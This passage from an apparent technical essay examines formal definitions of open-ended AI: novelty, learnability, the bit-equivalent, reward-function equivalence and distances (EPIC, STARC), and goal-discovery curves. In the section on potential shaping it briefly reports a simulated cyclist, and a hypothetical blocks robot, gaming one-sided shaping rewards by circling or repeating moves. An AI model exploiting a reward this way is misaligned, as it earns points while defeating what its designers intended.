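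Some of this work was clearly novel to experts. Another of OpenAI's October results disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that, roughly, no algorithm can solve a certain basic logic problem much faster than exhaustive search. 张 (2026) reports in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* that researchers generally believed the hypothesis and that hundreds of papers relied on it. An observer who shared that belief would have predicted the wrong answer.

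But even a discovery of this size can't show that a system is open-ended, because the novelty condition covers every later artifact. Suppose the blocks robot only repeats goal 6 from goal 7 onwards. The table of losses above would look the same, but each row would have a maximum, so the system would not be novel. A large discovery even makes the condition harder to meet, since an artifact that a frozen model predicts very badly must eventually be followed by one it predicts even worse. A pause in discoveries wouldn't show that a system had stopped being open-ended either, because that later artifact could still appear after the pause.

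The evidence on learnability is mixed. In the early October release, the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers depends on two other new results from the same batch, so someone who had read those would be better prepared for it. But OpenAI described its later manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still had to turn into understanding. The blog post *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* reports that the interesting steps of one proof were buried deep in the paper, and that a computer-checked version "doesn't give me any understanding". A correct proof can therefore teach readers little that would help them predict the next one.

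The finite version of the definition would be easier to test. Researchers could show mathematicians different shares of a model's earlier proofs, ask them to predict its later results, and record the prediction losses over a horizon of a few months. They would also have to decide what counts as the system. Leech and colleagues report that the 372 problems came from about 4,000 that people had posed to the model. If the system is the model alone, the sequence ends when the problems run out. The sequence could continue if the system includes the people who pose the problems, but then those people are setting the goals.

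## Hard cases for the 2024 definition

A system can be both novel and learnable without doing anything interesting. For example, the blocks robot could toss a coin before setting each goal. After heads, it would aim to slide the red block to a point one centimetre to the right of the previous target, and after tails, one centimetre to the left. The targets would form a random walk, a sequence in which each value is the previous one plus a random step.

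If the loss is the squared error, the best forecast is the average of the possible outcomes, and its expected loss is their variance, as Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. Left and right are equally likely, so the best forecast at time t is that every later target will equal the current one. Each step has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent steps add up. Since there are T − t steps between t and T,

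E[ℓ(t, T)] = T − t

The walk is novel, because a frozen model always has a larger expected loss on the next target than on the current one. It is also learnable, because each further target the observer sees reduces the expected loss by 1. The robot that added one new technique to each goal had the same losses. Nobody could tell from the losses alone whether a robot was acquiring skills or pushing a block at random.

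The television's noise added the same amount to every loss, so it didn't make the television novel. In a random walk the noise accumulates, so a forecast ten steps ahead includes the uncertainty of ten coin tosses. The observer learns only the block's current position from each new target.

### Counting only avoidable error

One repair is to count only the error that a better-informed forecaster could avoid. Bickford Smith and colleagues define a quantity of this kind, the expected loss of one forecaster minus the expected loss of a reference forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Whether the random walk still passes depends on what the reference forecaster knows:

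| The reference forecaster knows | Avoidable loss, random walk | Avoidable loss, robot with new techniques |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's past and its full design | 0 | T − t |
| The same, plus every future coin toss | T − t | T − t |

The repair works in the first row. Even someone with the robot's blueprints can't predict a coin toss, so the walk has no avoidable loss and isn't novel. The other robot still passes because the blueprints list the techniques it will use. But if the "coin" is a program that computes each toss from a starting number, a forecaster who knows that number can predict every toss, and the walk passes again.

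The repair therefore requires a second observer, whose knowledge somebody has to specify. Researchers usually call uncertainty due to chance "aleatoric" and uncertainty due to ignorance "epistemic", and they often define the epistemic part as whatever more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition conflicts with the field's standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. In Young's example, a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All the training data come from one place, where every observation is a coin toss unrelated to the bit, but a single observation from another place would reveal it. More data from the first place would never reveal the bit, even though the uncertainty about it is entirely due to ignorance. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the kinds of data someone can collect.

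Bickford Smith and colleagues similarly need to specify a loss, a learning method and a policy for gathering data before they can separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty. The choice of model also matters. *Position* (2025) points out that some researchers count an error as irreducible if no model in the observer's class can avoid it, while others count it as reducible because a model from a better class could avoid it.

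The repair can also make a system less learnable. Suppose the robot tosses two coins and shows the first only to the reference forecaster. Neither the observer nor the reference forecaster can predict the second coin, so the observer has no avoidable loss. The robot then announces whether the coins match. The reference forecaster can now work out the second coin, but the observer still can't. The observer's predictions are no worse, but its avoidable loss has risen from zero to one bit. Young uses the same arrangement of bits to show that new data can create epistemic uncertainty.

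The repair is still useful to an engineer who wrote the robot's program, because they can identify the random number generator and treat its output as unknowable. It is much harder to decide what a reference forecaster should know about an animal or a person.

### A counter and a cautious observer

A counter that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on is a hard case that involves no randomness. Suppose an observer always expects the last number to repeat, and its loss is the difference between the predicted and actual numbers. After seeing t numbers it predicts t, so its loss on number T is T − t, the same as for the random walk. The counter is therefore endlessly novel and learnable to this observer. An observer who has spotted the rule finds nothing new in the counter, as with the ever taller towers.

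It is tempting to dismiss the first observer as too simple to matter, but a sensible statistical model can have the same problem. Many methods protect themselves against noise by making their estimates smaller than the data suggest. An observer of this kind might assume, after t numbers, that the count goes up by t/(t + 1) each time instead of by 1. Its loss is then

ℓ(t, T) = (T − t) / (t + 1)

After nine numbers, the observer assumes steps of 0.9, and its prediction ten numbers ahead is wrong by 1. After 99 numbers, its prediction ten ahead is wrong by only 0.1. The observer has nearly worked out the rule, but its losses still rise without limit along each row of the table and fall from top to bottom in each column, so the counter is always open-ended for this observer. Requiring a minimum size for each rise wouldn't help, because even a tiny error per step eventually adds up to any amount.

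### Observers who know too much or remember too little

The Go oracle, who already knows perfect play, is the extreme case of an observer who has spotted the rule. A loss that counted wrongly predicted moves, rather than results against the oracle, might seem to make the policies novel to it, since knowing the best move doesn't tell you which mistakes a weaker player will make. Early policies could then surprise the oracle. But if later policies came closer to perfect play, they would make fewer mistakes and surprise the oracle less, so its losses would fall along the row instead of rising. (Where several moves are equally good, the oracle might still guess the wrong one.)

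"Learnable" in this definition means that the observer still has something left to learn. The oracle can't find anything learnable if its loss is already zero, because the loss can't fall further. The aircraft designs also aren't learnable for the superintelligent alien if it already predicts them perfectly, even though it understands them all.

A reader whose memory fills up has the opposite problem. We can put numbers on this with the robot that adds one technique to each goal, if we give the observer room to remember only three techniques:

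| Goals seen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on goal 6, unlimited memory | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss on goal 6, room for three techniques | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Later goals still get harder for a frozen model, so the robot remains novel. Learnability first fails at goal 5, because seeing goal 4 doesn't help an observer whose memory is already full. The robot is therefore open-ended for this observer only up to goal 4.

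Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about human technology. They think it remains open-ended for people only because we can compress knowledge into a form that our collective memory can hold. They add that a superintelligent system with a larger memory might still judge itself open-ended after people could no longer judge it so. In the example, a notebook would provide enough extra memory to make this difference. If the reader and the notebook together count as the observer, learnability lasts until the notebook is full.

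Limited memory doesn't matter for the random walk, because the observer needs to remember only the latest target. A forgetful observer would therefore find the coin-tossing robot open-ended forever and the robot that keeps acquiring techniques open-ended for just four goals. This is the reverse of what most people would want from the definition.

### Whether every longer history has to help

The learnability condition requires every longer history to reduce the expected loss, and a harmless change to the loss can decide whether a system meets it. For the random walk, we can compare squared error with absolute error, which is simply the distance between the forecast and the target:

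| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expected absolute error | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

After two steps, the target is equally likely to be back where it started or 2 cm away, so the average distance is 1 cm, the same as after one step. Predicting the target from one step before it instead of two therefore does not reduce the average absolute error. The walk is learnable under squared error but not under absolute error.

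The relaxed condition only requires that a longer history be very likely to help, but it is stricter in one respect because it compares the losses in a single run instead of the average losses. For the random walk, a forecast made one step before the target always has a squared error of 1, while a forecast made two steps before has a squared error of either 0 or 4, with equal probability. The older forecast is therefore better half the time, so the random walk fails the relaxed condition for any small δ even though it passes the original one.

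The robot with new techniques passes both versions because its losses fall in every run. So the relaxed version separates the two robots, but it doesn't exclude randomness in general. A robot can pass both versions while producing nothing but random numbers. Suppose its goal is to display a list of numbers, and each new goal repeats the old list and adds a random number between 1 and 1,000. The observer remembers the list, guesses 1 for every entry it hasn't seen, and counts its wrong entries as the loss. Longer lists contain more wrong guesses, so the goals are novel. Seeing one more list reduces the loss unless the new entry is 1, which has a probability of 0.001.

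Hughes and colleagues also mention a version of novelty that requires only that the frozen model's loss be unlikely to fall from one artifact to a later one. They call this a weakening too, but it is stricter in one respect, because the original condition allows any number of falls as long as a higher loss eventually follows.

### What a finite record can show

Even if somebody could measure every loss exactly, they would only have a finite record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* calls a hypothesis verifiable if a finite number of observations will eventually establish it whenever it is true, and refutable if a finite number will eventually rule it out whenever it is false. "Some raven is not black" is verifiable but not refutable, because one white raven establishes it but no number of black ravens rules it out. The reverse holds for "All ravens are black."

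Learnability is a universal claim, like "all ravens are black". Its formula contains three "for all" quantifiers, so a single case in which a longer history fails to help refutes it. No finite number of successes can confirm it, because the next artifact might be an exception.

For novelty, the 2024 definition requires that every artifact is eventually followed by a less predictable one. A run of increasingly unpredictable artifacts can't confirm this, because the run might end, and a pause can't refute it, because a less predictable artifact might still appear. The same applies to AI's mathematical discoveries.

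A less demanding standard lets an observer change its mind as long as it eventually settles on the truth. Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, call a method that meets this standard a limiting verifier. It must eventually settle on a hypothesis if and only if the hypothesis is true.

By this standard, an observer can find out that a system has run out of novelty. The observer numbers all the pairs of a frozen model and a later artifact. At every moment, it picks the first pair on its list whose loss no subsequent artifact has exceeded, and bets that none ever will. If the system isn't novel, at least one pair's loss is never exceeded, so the bet eventually stops changing. If the system is novel, every pair's loss is eventually exceeded, so the bet keeps changing. The observer can therefore end up permanently right that a system has run out, though it never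 knows that it has reached that point.

No method can do the same for novelty. For any method, we can imagine a system that repeats itself whenever the method outputs "novel" and sets a new high whenever it doesn't. If the method eventually outputs only "novel", the system repeats itself from then on, so the method is wrong. Otherwise, the system keeps setting new highs and is therefore novel, but the method fails to identify it as such.

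Randomness also makes learnability harder to refute, because researchers can only estimate expected losses from copies of the system. Genin and Kelly show that random samples can refute the hypothesis that a coin's bias is exactly 0.5 but can never verify it. For the same reason, if losses vary from run to run, samples can't establish that two expected losses are exactly equal. The observer with a full memory had a loss of 3 whether it had seen three goals or five, but if its losses had been noisy, no number of copies could have shown that the extra goals made no difference at all. Samples can refute learnability only if a longer history makes predictions worse on average, and even then with a small chance of error.

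### Useful information and the bit-equivalent

Zhu and Van Roy (2026) argue in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable policies without acquiring any information that improves its performance. Random walks support this argument, because a student's exam marks could follow one and would then be novel and learnable even if the student never got any better. But this counts against the 2024 definition only if open-endedness is supposed to mean growing capability, and someone who studies evolution or art may have no reason to require that.

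Their alternative applies to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. The agent doesn't know some fact about the environment, θ, such as how much each machine pays on average. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that the agent's choice of action must contain to earn ρ on average:

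B(ρ) = inf I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A with an average reward of at least ρ

Here "inf" means the greatest lower bound, and the mutual information I(θ; A) measures how much someone could learn about θ by seeing the agent's action.

In a simple example, a block is hidden under one of two boxes with equal probability, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for choosing the box with the block and 0 otherwise. An agent that guesses blindly averages 0.5, so the bit-equivalent of 0.5 is zero. To get 1 every time, the agent must know which box has the block, which takes 1 bit. An average of 0.75 takes only about 0.19 bits.

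For each round, Zhu and Van Roy take the bit-equivalent of the agent's expected reward, then average over the first T rounds. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T. A robot that wanders at random and earns nothing doesn't meet this condition, because earning nothing requires no information. Large rewards aren't enough either. If a robot could build a tower of any height and earned a point for each block, it could earn any amount of reward without learning anything.

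Several classical bandit problems fail the test:

| Bandit problem | Why it isn't open-ended |
|---|---|
| A finite number K of actions | Specifying one of K actions takes at most log K units of information |
| Reward is a weighted sum of d features, with Gaussian noise | Information grows only in proportion to d log T |
| Reward is a random function of the action under standard smoothness assumptions, with Gaussian noise | Information grows more slowly than T |
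| Infinitely many actions with unrelated average rewards | After T rounds the agent has tried at most T actions, and specifying the best of them takes at most log T units |

The first row shows why Zhu and Van Roy count only useful information. If a machine's payout is an exact decimal number and there is no noise, one pull reveals infinitely many digits, and thus infinite information. But the agent needs only enough to choose the right machine.

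One environment that meets the definition is the insatiable linear bandit. It is like an endless row of switches, and the agent may turn on any finite number of them. Each switch has a hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, and the reward is the sum of the values of the switches that are on, plus noise. Turning on an untested switch loses 1 on average, but about 16% of switches have positive values. An agent that knew the values and turned on only the positive ones would gain an average of about 0.083 per switch examined. Zhu and Van Roy prove that each unit of expected reward requires at least two nats of information (about 2.9 bits), so the agent can earn more only by learning about more switches.

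Standard learning methods fail here. An agent that considers only the first M switches can use at most M log 2 nats of information. Thompson sampling draws a random guess about the environment from the agent's current beliefs, then acts as if the guess were true. With infinitely many untested switches, infinitely many look good in any guess, so the method calls for turning on more switches than the rules allow. If we limit it to the first M switches, its expected reward falls without limit as M grows. A modified version succeeds by starting with a few switches and gradually considering more, but the designer has to supply the schedule.

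Zhu and Van Roy also describe a version in which the reward always lies between 0 and 1, and it also meets the definition. Their lower bound on the information needed rises by about 4.6 nats when the average reward goes from 0.99 to 0.999, and by the same amount again from 0.999 to 0.9999. An agent can therefore achieve open-ended learning even when its performance has almost stopped improving, which is awkward for a definition that Zhu and Van Roy introduced to capture growing capability.

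### Where the observer went

The bit-equivalent depends on someone's knowledge, even though its definition doesn't mention an observer. Zhu and Van Roy treat θ as random because its probabilities, known as the prior, represent what the agent's designer doesn't know before the agent starts. Someone who already knew the value of every switch would be in much the same position as the Go oracle. θ would be certain for that person, so no action could contain information about it. The bit-equivalent of every attainable reward would then be zero, and the same row of switches would not be open-ended.

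The reward replaces the loss in determining which information counts. If the blocks robot earned rewards only for putting blocks in the right places, learning about tilt would count only when it helped with that. The result therefore still depends on the observer, which now consists of the prior and the reward. But it isn't a matter of taste, because it follows by proof once someone has specified both.

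This definition would be difficult to apply to an agent that sets its own goals, because each goal has its own reward, whereas the bit-equivalent requires one reward function for the whole run. Zhu and Van Roy also acknowledge that their definition covers only bandits, and leave environments that change or have a state to future work. The blocks robot's table has a state, because a tower the robot builds now affects what it can do next. An engineer could extend the definition to such environments and choose a reward independent of the robot's own goals, such as how many useful tasks it can perform. The bit-equivalent would then measure how much the robot has to know to do well by the engineer's standard, but the robot could do better by that standard while pursuing the same goals as before.

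## When two goals count as the same goal

To say that a robot is pursuing the same goals as before, we need to be able to tell when two goals are the same. Sigaud and colleagues leave that judgement to an observer. They call a process open-ended if, from the observer's perspective, it always eventually produces something new, and they call a learning problem open-ended if its goals come from such a process, whether those goals originate with the agent, its environment or other people. The observer only has to say whether each goal is new, and doesn't have to make predictions as the observer in the 2024 definition does.

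An open-ended process must generate infinitely many distinct goals. Let N(t) be the number of distinct goals generated up to time t. By definition, a new goal appears at some later time t′, so N(t′) is at least N(t) + 1. Repeating this argument from t′ onward shows that N eventually exceeds any finite number.

The proof assumes that the observer never counts a repeat as new. If an observer remembered only the latest goal, a robot that alternated between "stack two" and "stack three" would meet the definition forever with just two goals. Sigaud and colleagues avoid this by having the observer compare each artifact with all the previous ones.

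A system with a finite list of goals therefore can't be open-ended, whether it has the 35 arrangements of the three-block arm or the roughly 70,000 of the five-block version. Sigaud and colleagues accept that a finite supply may be enough in practice, because agents don't last forever. At one new arrangement an hour, the five-block arm would take about eight years to go through them all.

### Two trivial cases and two remedies

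An infinite supply of goals can still be trivial. Sigaud and colleagues give the examples of counting to ever larger numbers and travelling at ever higher speeds that approach a limit. A robot with a top speed of 10 km/h could aim for 9 km/h, then 9.9, then 9.99, and so on without end.

They suggest two remedies. The first is a more demanding observer, who requires goals to be "substantially new" or "interestingly new". If targets had to differ by at least 0.1 km/h, nothing after 9.9 would count, and no sequence of speeds up to 10 km/h could contain more than 101 new targets. But a minimum difference doesn't rule out the counting example. If numbers had to differ by at least 100, the robot could still count to 100, then 200, then 300. The observer would have to treat all counting as one goal to exclude these.

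The second remedy is to pose a second-order problem, in which new goal spaces must keep appearing as well as new goals. The blocks robot would have to keep finding new kinds of fact to set goals about, such as a block's tilt and then the sound it makes when it lands.

Sigaud and colleagues concede that the goal spaces can be trivial too. For example, the robot could set goals for where the red block will be after one second, then after two seconds, then three. These are different goal spaces, but the robot is only counting again. A third process that generates kinds of goal space could produce trivial variations in the same way. Both remedies therefore depend on a rule for what counts as the same, and so does any attempt to plot how fast an agent discovers new goals.

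### Five ways to compare two goals

Linguists distinguish the form of a sentence from its meaning, since two sentences can describe the same event in different words. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, apply this distinction to goals. They treat the numbers in a reward function as form, since a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Two reward functions have the same meaning if they produce the same preferences between ways of behaving.

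A comparison of goals can look at their form, their meaning or their effects on the learner. Suppose the blocks robot has four blocks and a grip that never slips. Above the table is a bell that rings when the top of a four-block tower pushes against it. The room is otherwise empty, so nobody can ring the bell by hand. Adding a block to the tower or removing one costs 1 point, success earns 20 points, and each trial lasts until the robot succeeds. Here are four goals:

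| Goal | Words | Test of success | Other points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Stack four" | Four blocks are in one tower | None |
| Hinted | "Make a tower of four" | Four blocks are in one tower | +3 for each block added, −3 for each block removed |
| Careful | "Stack four" | Four blocks are in one tower | −5 each time a block slips from the grip |
| Bell | "Ring the bell" | The bell rings | None |

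We can compare them in five ways:

- **Wording:** the goals use the same words.
- **Outcome:** any situation that passes one test would pass the other, including situations that can't arise in this room.
- **Reward:** the two reward functions favour the same behaviour in any surroundings.
- **Behaviour:** the best behaviour is the same in this room.
- **Learning:** an hour's practice teaches a beginner the same things.

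The table shows which pairs count as the same goal:

| Pair | Wording | Outcome | Reward | Behaviour | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and Hinted | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plain and Careful | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plain and Bell | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hinted and Careful | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hinted and Bell | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Careful and Bell | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

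No two columns are alike. The four goals count as one goal by behaviour, two by outcome or learning, and three by wording or reward. "Balance one on its edge" would differ from all four in every column, so the choice of comparison matters most for closely related goals.

Plain and Careful have different rewards because they would favour different behaviour if the grip could slip. Suppose a quick grip took one move but slipped a fifth of the time, while a careful grip took two moves and never slipped. The quick grip would need 1.25 moves per block on average, so it would be better under Plain. Under Careful, slips would raise the quick grip's average loss to 2.5 points per block, so the careful grip would be better because it would lose only 2.

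Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give a similar example on a three-by-three grid. Two reward functions lead to the same best route if the agent always moves where it intends. If the agent might slip, then under one of them the agent does better to take a small penalty in order to stay away from a "cliff" with a larger penalty.

Wording can mislead us about whether two goals are the same. Plain and Careful use the same words for different rewards, and Plain and Hinted use different words for rewards that always favour the same behaviour. One way to remove the effect of wording is to write each goal as a program that computes a score, as *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) does for single-player games that people made up. Writing goals this way makes the test explicit, but the programs for Plain and Hinted would still look different.

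A goal can also sound like an obvious combination of old goals and still require new behaviour. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that has learned one route that reaches a big cheese and a small blue one, and another that reaches the big cheese and a small pink one. If the rat wants all three, it needs a new route, because averaging the two it knows might take it straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones.

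The learning column depends on the learner. A beginner is unlikely to finish a tower in its first hour, so under Plain, Careful and Bell it would learn only that moving blocks loses points. Under Hinted, each block it added would earn 3 − 1 = 2 points, which would encourage it to add more. A robot that could already stack three blocks might learn to stack a fourth in an hour under any of the goals.

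Visús, García and Fernández (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, suggest that the best measure of how similar two tasks are may in some ways be how much it helps to reuse what was learned on one for the other. They add that this benefit is often hard to compute before solving the second task. By this standard, we may not know whether a goal is new until the agent has practised it.

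### Changes to a reward that preserve the best behaviour

Of the five comparisons, the one between reward functions has the most exact theory. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best, but adding rewards can. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment in which a simulated cyclist earned points for riding towards a goal but lost none for riding away from it, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

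The blocks robot would do something similar if its hints rewarded adding blocks without penalising their removal. Here are its total points for three ways of reaching the four-block tower:

| Behaviour | Plain | Hinted | +3 for adding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds four blocks | 16 | 28 | 28 |
| Also removes and replaces a block once | 14 | 26 | 29 |
| Also removes and replaces a block ten times | −4 | 8 | 38 |

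The one-sided hints let the robot earn more the longer it wastes time. Hints in both directions raise every total by exactly 12 points compared with Plain, so the order stays the same.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out the general rule. Give each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential. Then for each move from s to s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

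where γ is the discount, a number that makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. In the Hinted goal, Φ is three times the number of blocks in the tower and γ is 1. The terms in between cancel, so the hints in a trial always add up to the final potential minus the starting one, or 12 − 0. If γ is below 1 and the run never ends, they add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. The robot can't change that total by what it does.

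This method is called potential shaping. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from positive scaling, it is the only kind of change that is safe without further assumptions about the environment. Gleave and colleagues therefore call two reward functions equivalent if, for some potential Φ and some positive number λ,

R₂(s, a, s′) = λR₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every situation s, action a and next situation s′. They found that the set of best behaviours is then the same however the environment responds to the agent's actions.

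Tasks that can end in several ways need an extra condition. Suppose the robot can stop at any time, and adding a fourth block topples the tower 70% of the time and ends the trial. Under Plain, trying for four earns an average of 0.3 × 20 − 4 = 2 points, and stopping at three earns −3. Under Hinted, trying for four earns 0.3 × 32 − 4 = 5.6, but stopping at three earns 9 − 3 = 6, so the hints change the best behaviour. The standard solution, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, is to set the potential to zero wherever a trial can end. The robot then loses its hint points when it stops.

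Many more reward functions are equivalent if we consider only one environment. In the room where the grip never slips, Plain and Careful give identical rewards for everything that can happen. Raising the penalty for removing a block from 1 point to 100 would also not change the best behaviour there.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue these cases by what someone wants to compute from a reward function. They count two reward functions as the same if they give the same result. Many reward functions count as the same if the result is only the best behaviour, but far fewer do if the result is the expected total reward after each possible first action.

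This makes the dependence on an observer's purpose mathematically precise. But Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions can be equivalent in one environment and arbitrarily different in another, whenever the same action has different effects in the two environments.

The theory also leaves out some goals. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by a reward function that depends only on the current step. An example from *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) is "always go in the same direction". If always going left and always going right are both best, then any mixture of the two is also best, even though switching direction violates the goal. The blocks robot could have this goal if it recorded its first direction as part of the current situation, but then someone would have to decide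 what else it should record.

### The distance between two reward functions

Equivalence gives a yes-or-no answer. To measure how different two reward functions are, Gleave and colleagues developed the EPIC distance, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward function into a standard form that removes potential shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

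The capital letters stand for situations and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over them. So we take the reward for a move, subtract the average reward for moves out of s, add γ times the average for moves out of s′, and subtract γ times the overall average.

For example, suppose a block is either flat or on its edge, and at each step the robot chooses the block's next position. Let γ be 0.5, and let both positions be equally likely in the averages. The goal "keep it on its edge" gives a point for every step that ends with the block on its edge. The second column of numbers adds hints with a potential of 2 when the block is on its edge and 0 when it is flat. The goal "tip it up" gives a point only for moving the block from flat to edge.

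| Step | "Keep it on its edge" | The same with hints | Standard form of both | "Tip it up" | Standard form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat to flat | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Flat to edge | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Edge to flat | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Edge to edge | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 |

The hints make the rewards look very different, but the standard forms are identical. For example, the calculation for flat to edge with hints is 2 − 1 + 0.5 × (−1) − 0 = 0.5.

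EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms, which also removes differences of scale:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 when the forms match perfectly and 1 when they are exact opposites. The two versions of "keep it on its edge" are at distance 0. ρ is about 0.45 between "keep it on its edge" and "tip it up", so the distance is about 0.53.

That result gives all four steps equal weight, but other weightings can make the same two goals identical or opposite. If we keep the same standard forms but count only steps from flat, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0, because both goals require the robot to tip up a flat block. If we count only steps from edge, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1, because one goal requires leaving the block on its edge and the other requires laying it flat so that the robot can tip it up again.

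Gleave and colleagues recommend giving weight to a broad range of plausible situations, which rules out both extremes. They tested how much the choice of situations matters in a maze where a moving point has to get round a wall to reach its target. They learned four reward functions from data and measured how far each was from the true reward. Across three ways of choosing the situations, each distance changed by less than a factor of two, and the ranking of the four stayed the same.

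They also designed a reward function, Mirage, to make the measure give a misleadingly low distance. It matched the true reward except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where its reward was higher than at the target. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 when the situations came from random movement, 0.00005 when they came from an expert, and 0.397 when they came from a mixture of the two. Agents trained on Mirage did much worse in the maze, averaging −30.4 points against −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

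Researchers also disagree about whether a comparison of two goals should include situations that can't occur. Gleave and colleagues include them because they might be possible in another environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward function is often inaccurate outside the situations it was trained on, and proposes a distance that takes the environment's behaviour into account.

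*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) goes further and defines a family of distances between reward functions in a given environment. A STARC distance removes potential shaping from each reward function, along with any difference that doesn't affect average rewards in that environment. It then divides what remains by its size and measures how far apart the two results are. The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all possible behaviours the same way, not just when they agree on the best one.

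STARC distances also limit regret, which here means the score an agent loses under one reward function by switching to a behaviour that the other function ranks at least as high. The worst-case regret, relative to the range of possible scores, is guaranteed to be small when the distance is small and large when it is large. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, regret had a correlation of 0.778 with EPIC and 0.856 with a comparable STARC distance.

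Skalse and colleagues describe this as essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between reward functions. They prove that any two distances with these guarantees agree to within constant factors. That is strong support for STARC as a measure of regret, but constant factors can matter when we want to know which of two goals is newer. In the example with one block, a standard STARC method gives the same standard forms as EPIC. We can then measure size and distance by the sum of the absolute values, the root of the sum of squares or the largest absolute value. Here are the distances from "keep it on its edge", scaled so that the maximum is 1:

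| Goal | Sum | Root of squares | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tip it up" | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| "Tip it either way" | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The two new goals are equally far from the old one by the first measure, but by the last, "tip it either way" is 1.5 times as far from it as the other new goal. All three measures are valid STARC distances.

In large environments, a STARC distance may hardly separate goals. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that almost all reward functions are about equally far apart on one such measure. If a robot drew its reward functions at random, nearly every new goal would get about the same novelty score, much as we would expect from the ugly duckling theorem. An agent's real goals are unlikely to be that random, so the measure may still separate them.

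Regret is also only one possible reason to care whether goals differ. Gleave, Skalse and their colleagues wanted to check whether a reward function learned from people matches what those people want. Regret is a sensible standard for that, but it can give odd results when used to judge novelty. In the room with the bell, the STARC distance between any two of Plain, Hinted, Careful and Bell is zero. So if the robot had only ever stacked four blocks for the sake of the tower, and then began stacking them to ring the bell, this would not count as a new goal under STARC. But if somebody lowered the bell so that a three-block tower could ring it, Plain and Bell would count as different goals, even though neither reward function had changed.

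## How experiments have measured new goals

Once an observer has a rule for deciding whether two goals are the same, it can count an agent's new goals and plot the running total. Sigaud and colleagues suggest using this goal-discovery curve to judge whether the agent is open-ended. The agent is open-ended if the total would keep growing without limit, whether logarithmically, linearly or faster, but not if it approaches a constant.

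### Extrapolating a goal-discovery curve

Researchers have to extrapolate from the part of the curve they have seen. Suppose one robot's total after t days is 100 · ln(1 + t/100) and another's is 236t / (t + 240). The first total grows without limit, while the second never reaches 236. Here are both, rounded to whole goals:

| Day | Logarithmic curve | Saturating curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 18 |
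| 40 | 34 | 34 |
| 60 | 47 | 47 |
| 80 | 59 | 59 |
| 100 | 69 | 69 |
| 365 | 154 | 142 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 190 |
| 10,000 | 462 | 230 |

Over the first 100 days, the two totals never differ by more than a quarter of a goal, so even an engineer with perfect records could only guess on day 100 which robot was open-ended. After a year the gap is still less than a tenth of either total, and real totals also vary by chance.

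The three-block arm can express only 35 goals, so we know without fitting anything that its curve will level off. The shape of the curve alone would be much weaker evidence of this.

The curve also depends on which of the five ways of comparing goals the observer uses. Sigaud and colleagues let researchers count either the goals an agent discovers or the goals it masters, and an agent that discovers hundreds of goals might master only a few.

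Another approach, by Cartoni and Baldassarre, avoids counting goals. The agent first spends a long time in an environment with no goals or rewards from outside. Researchers then test it on tasks drawn at random from everything that environment allows, so they can compare agents that have set themselves completely different goals. But the test measures what an agent has learned, not whether it would keep finding new goals, so an agent that stopped setting goals long ago could still score highly.

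### Comparing challenges by how they rank agents

In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) plotted a curve of this kind for POET, a program that evolves terrains together with agents that learn to cross them. Crossing a particular terrain can be treated as a goal, so they were asking whether the program kept producing new goals.

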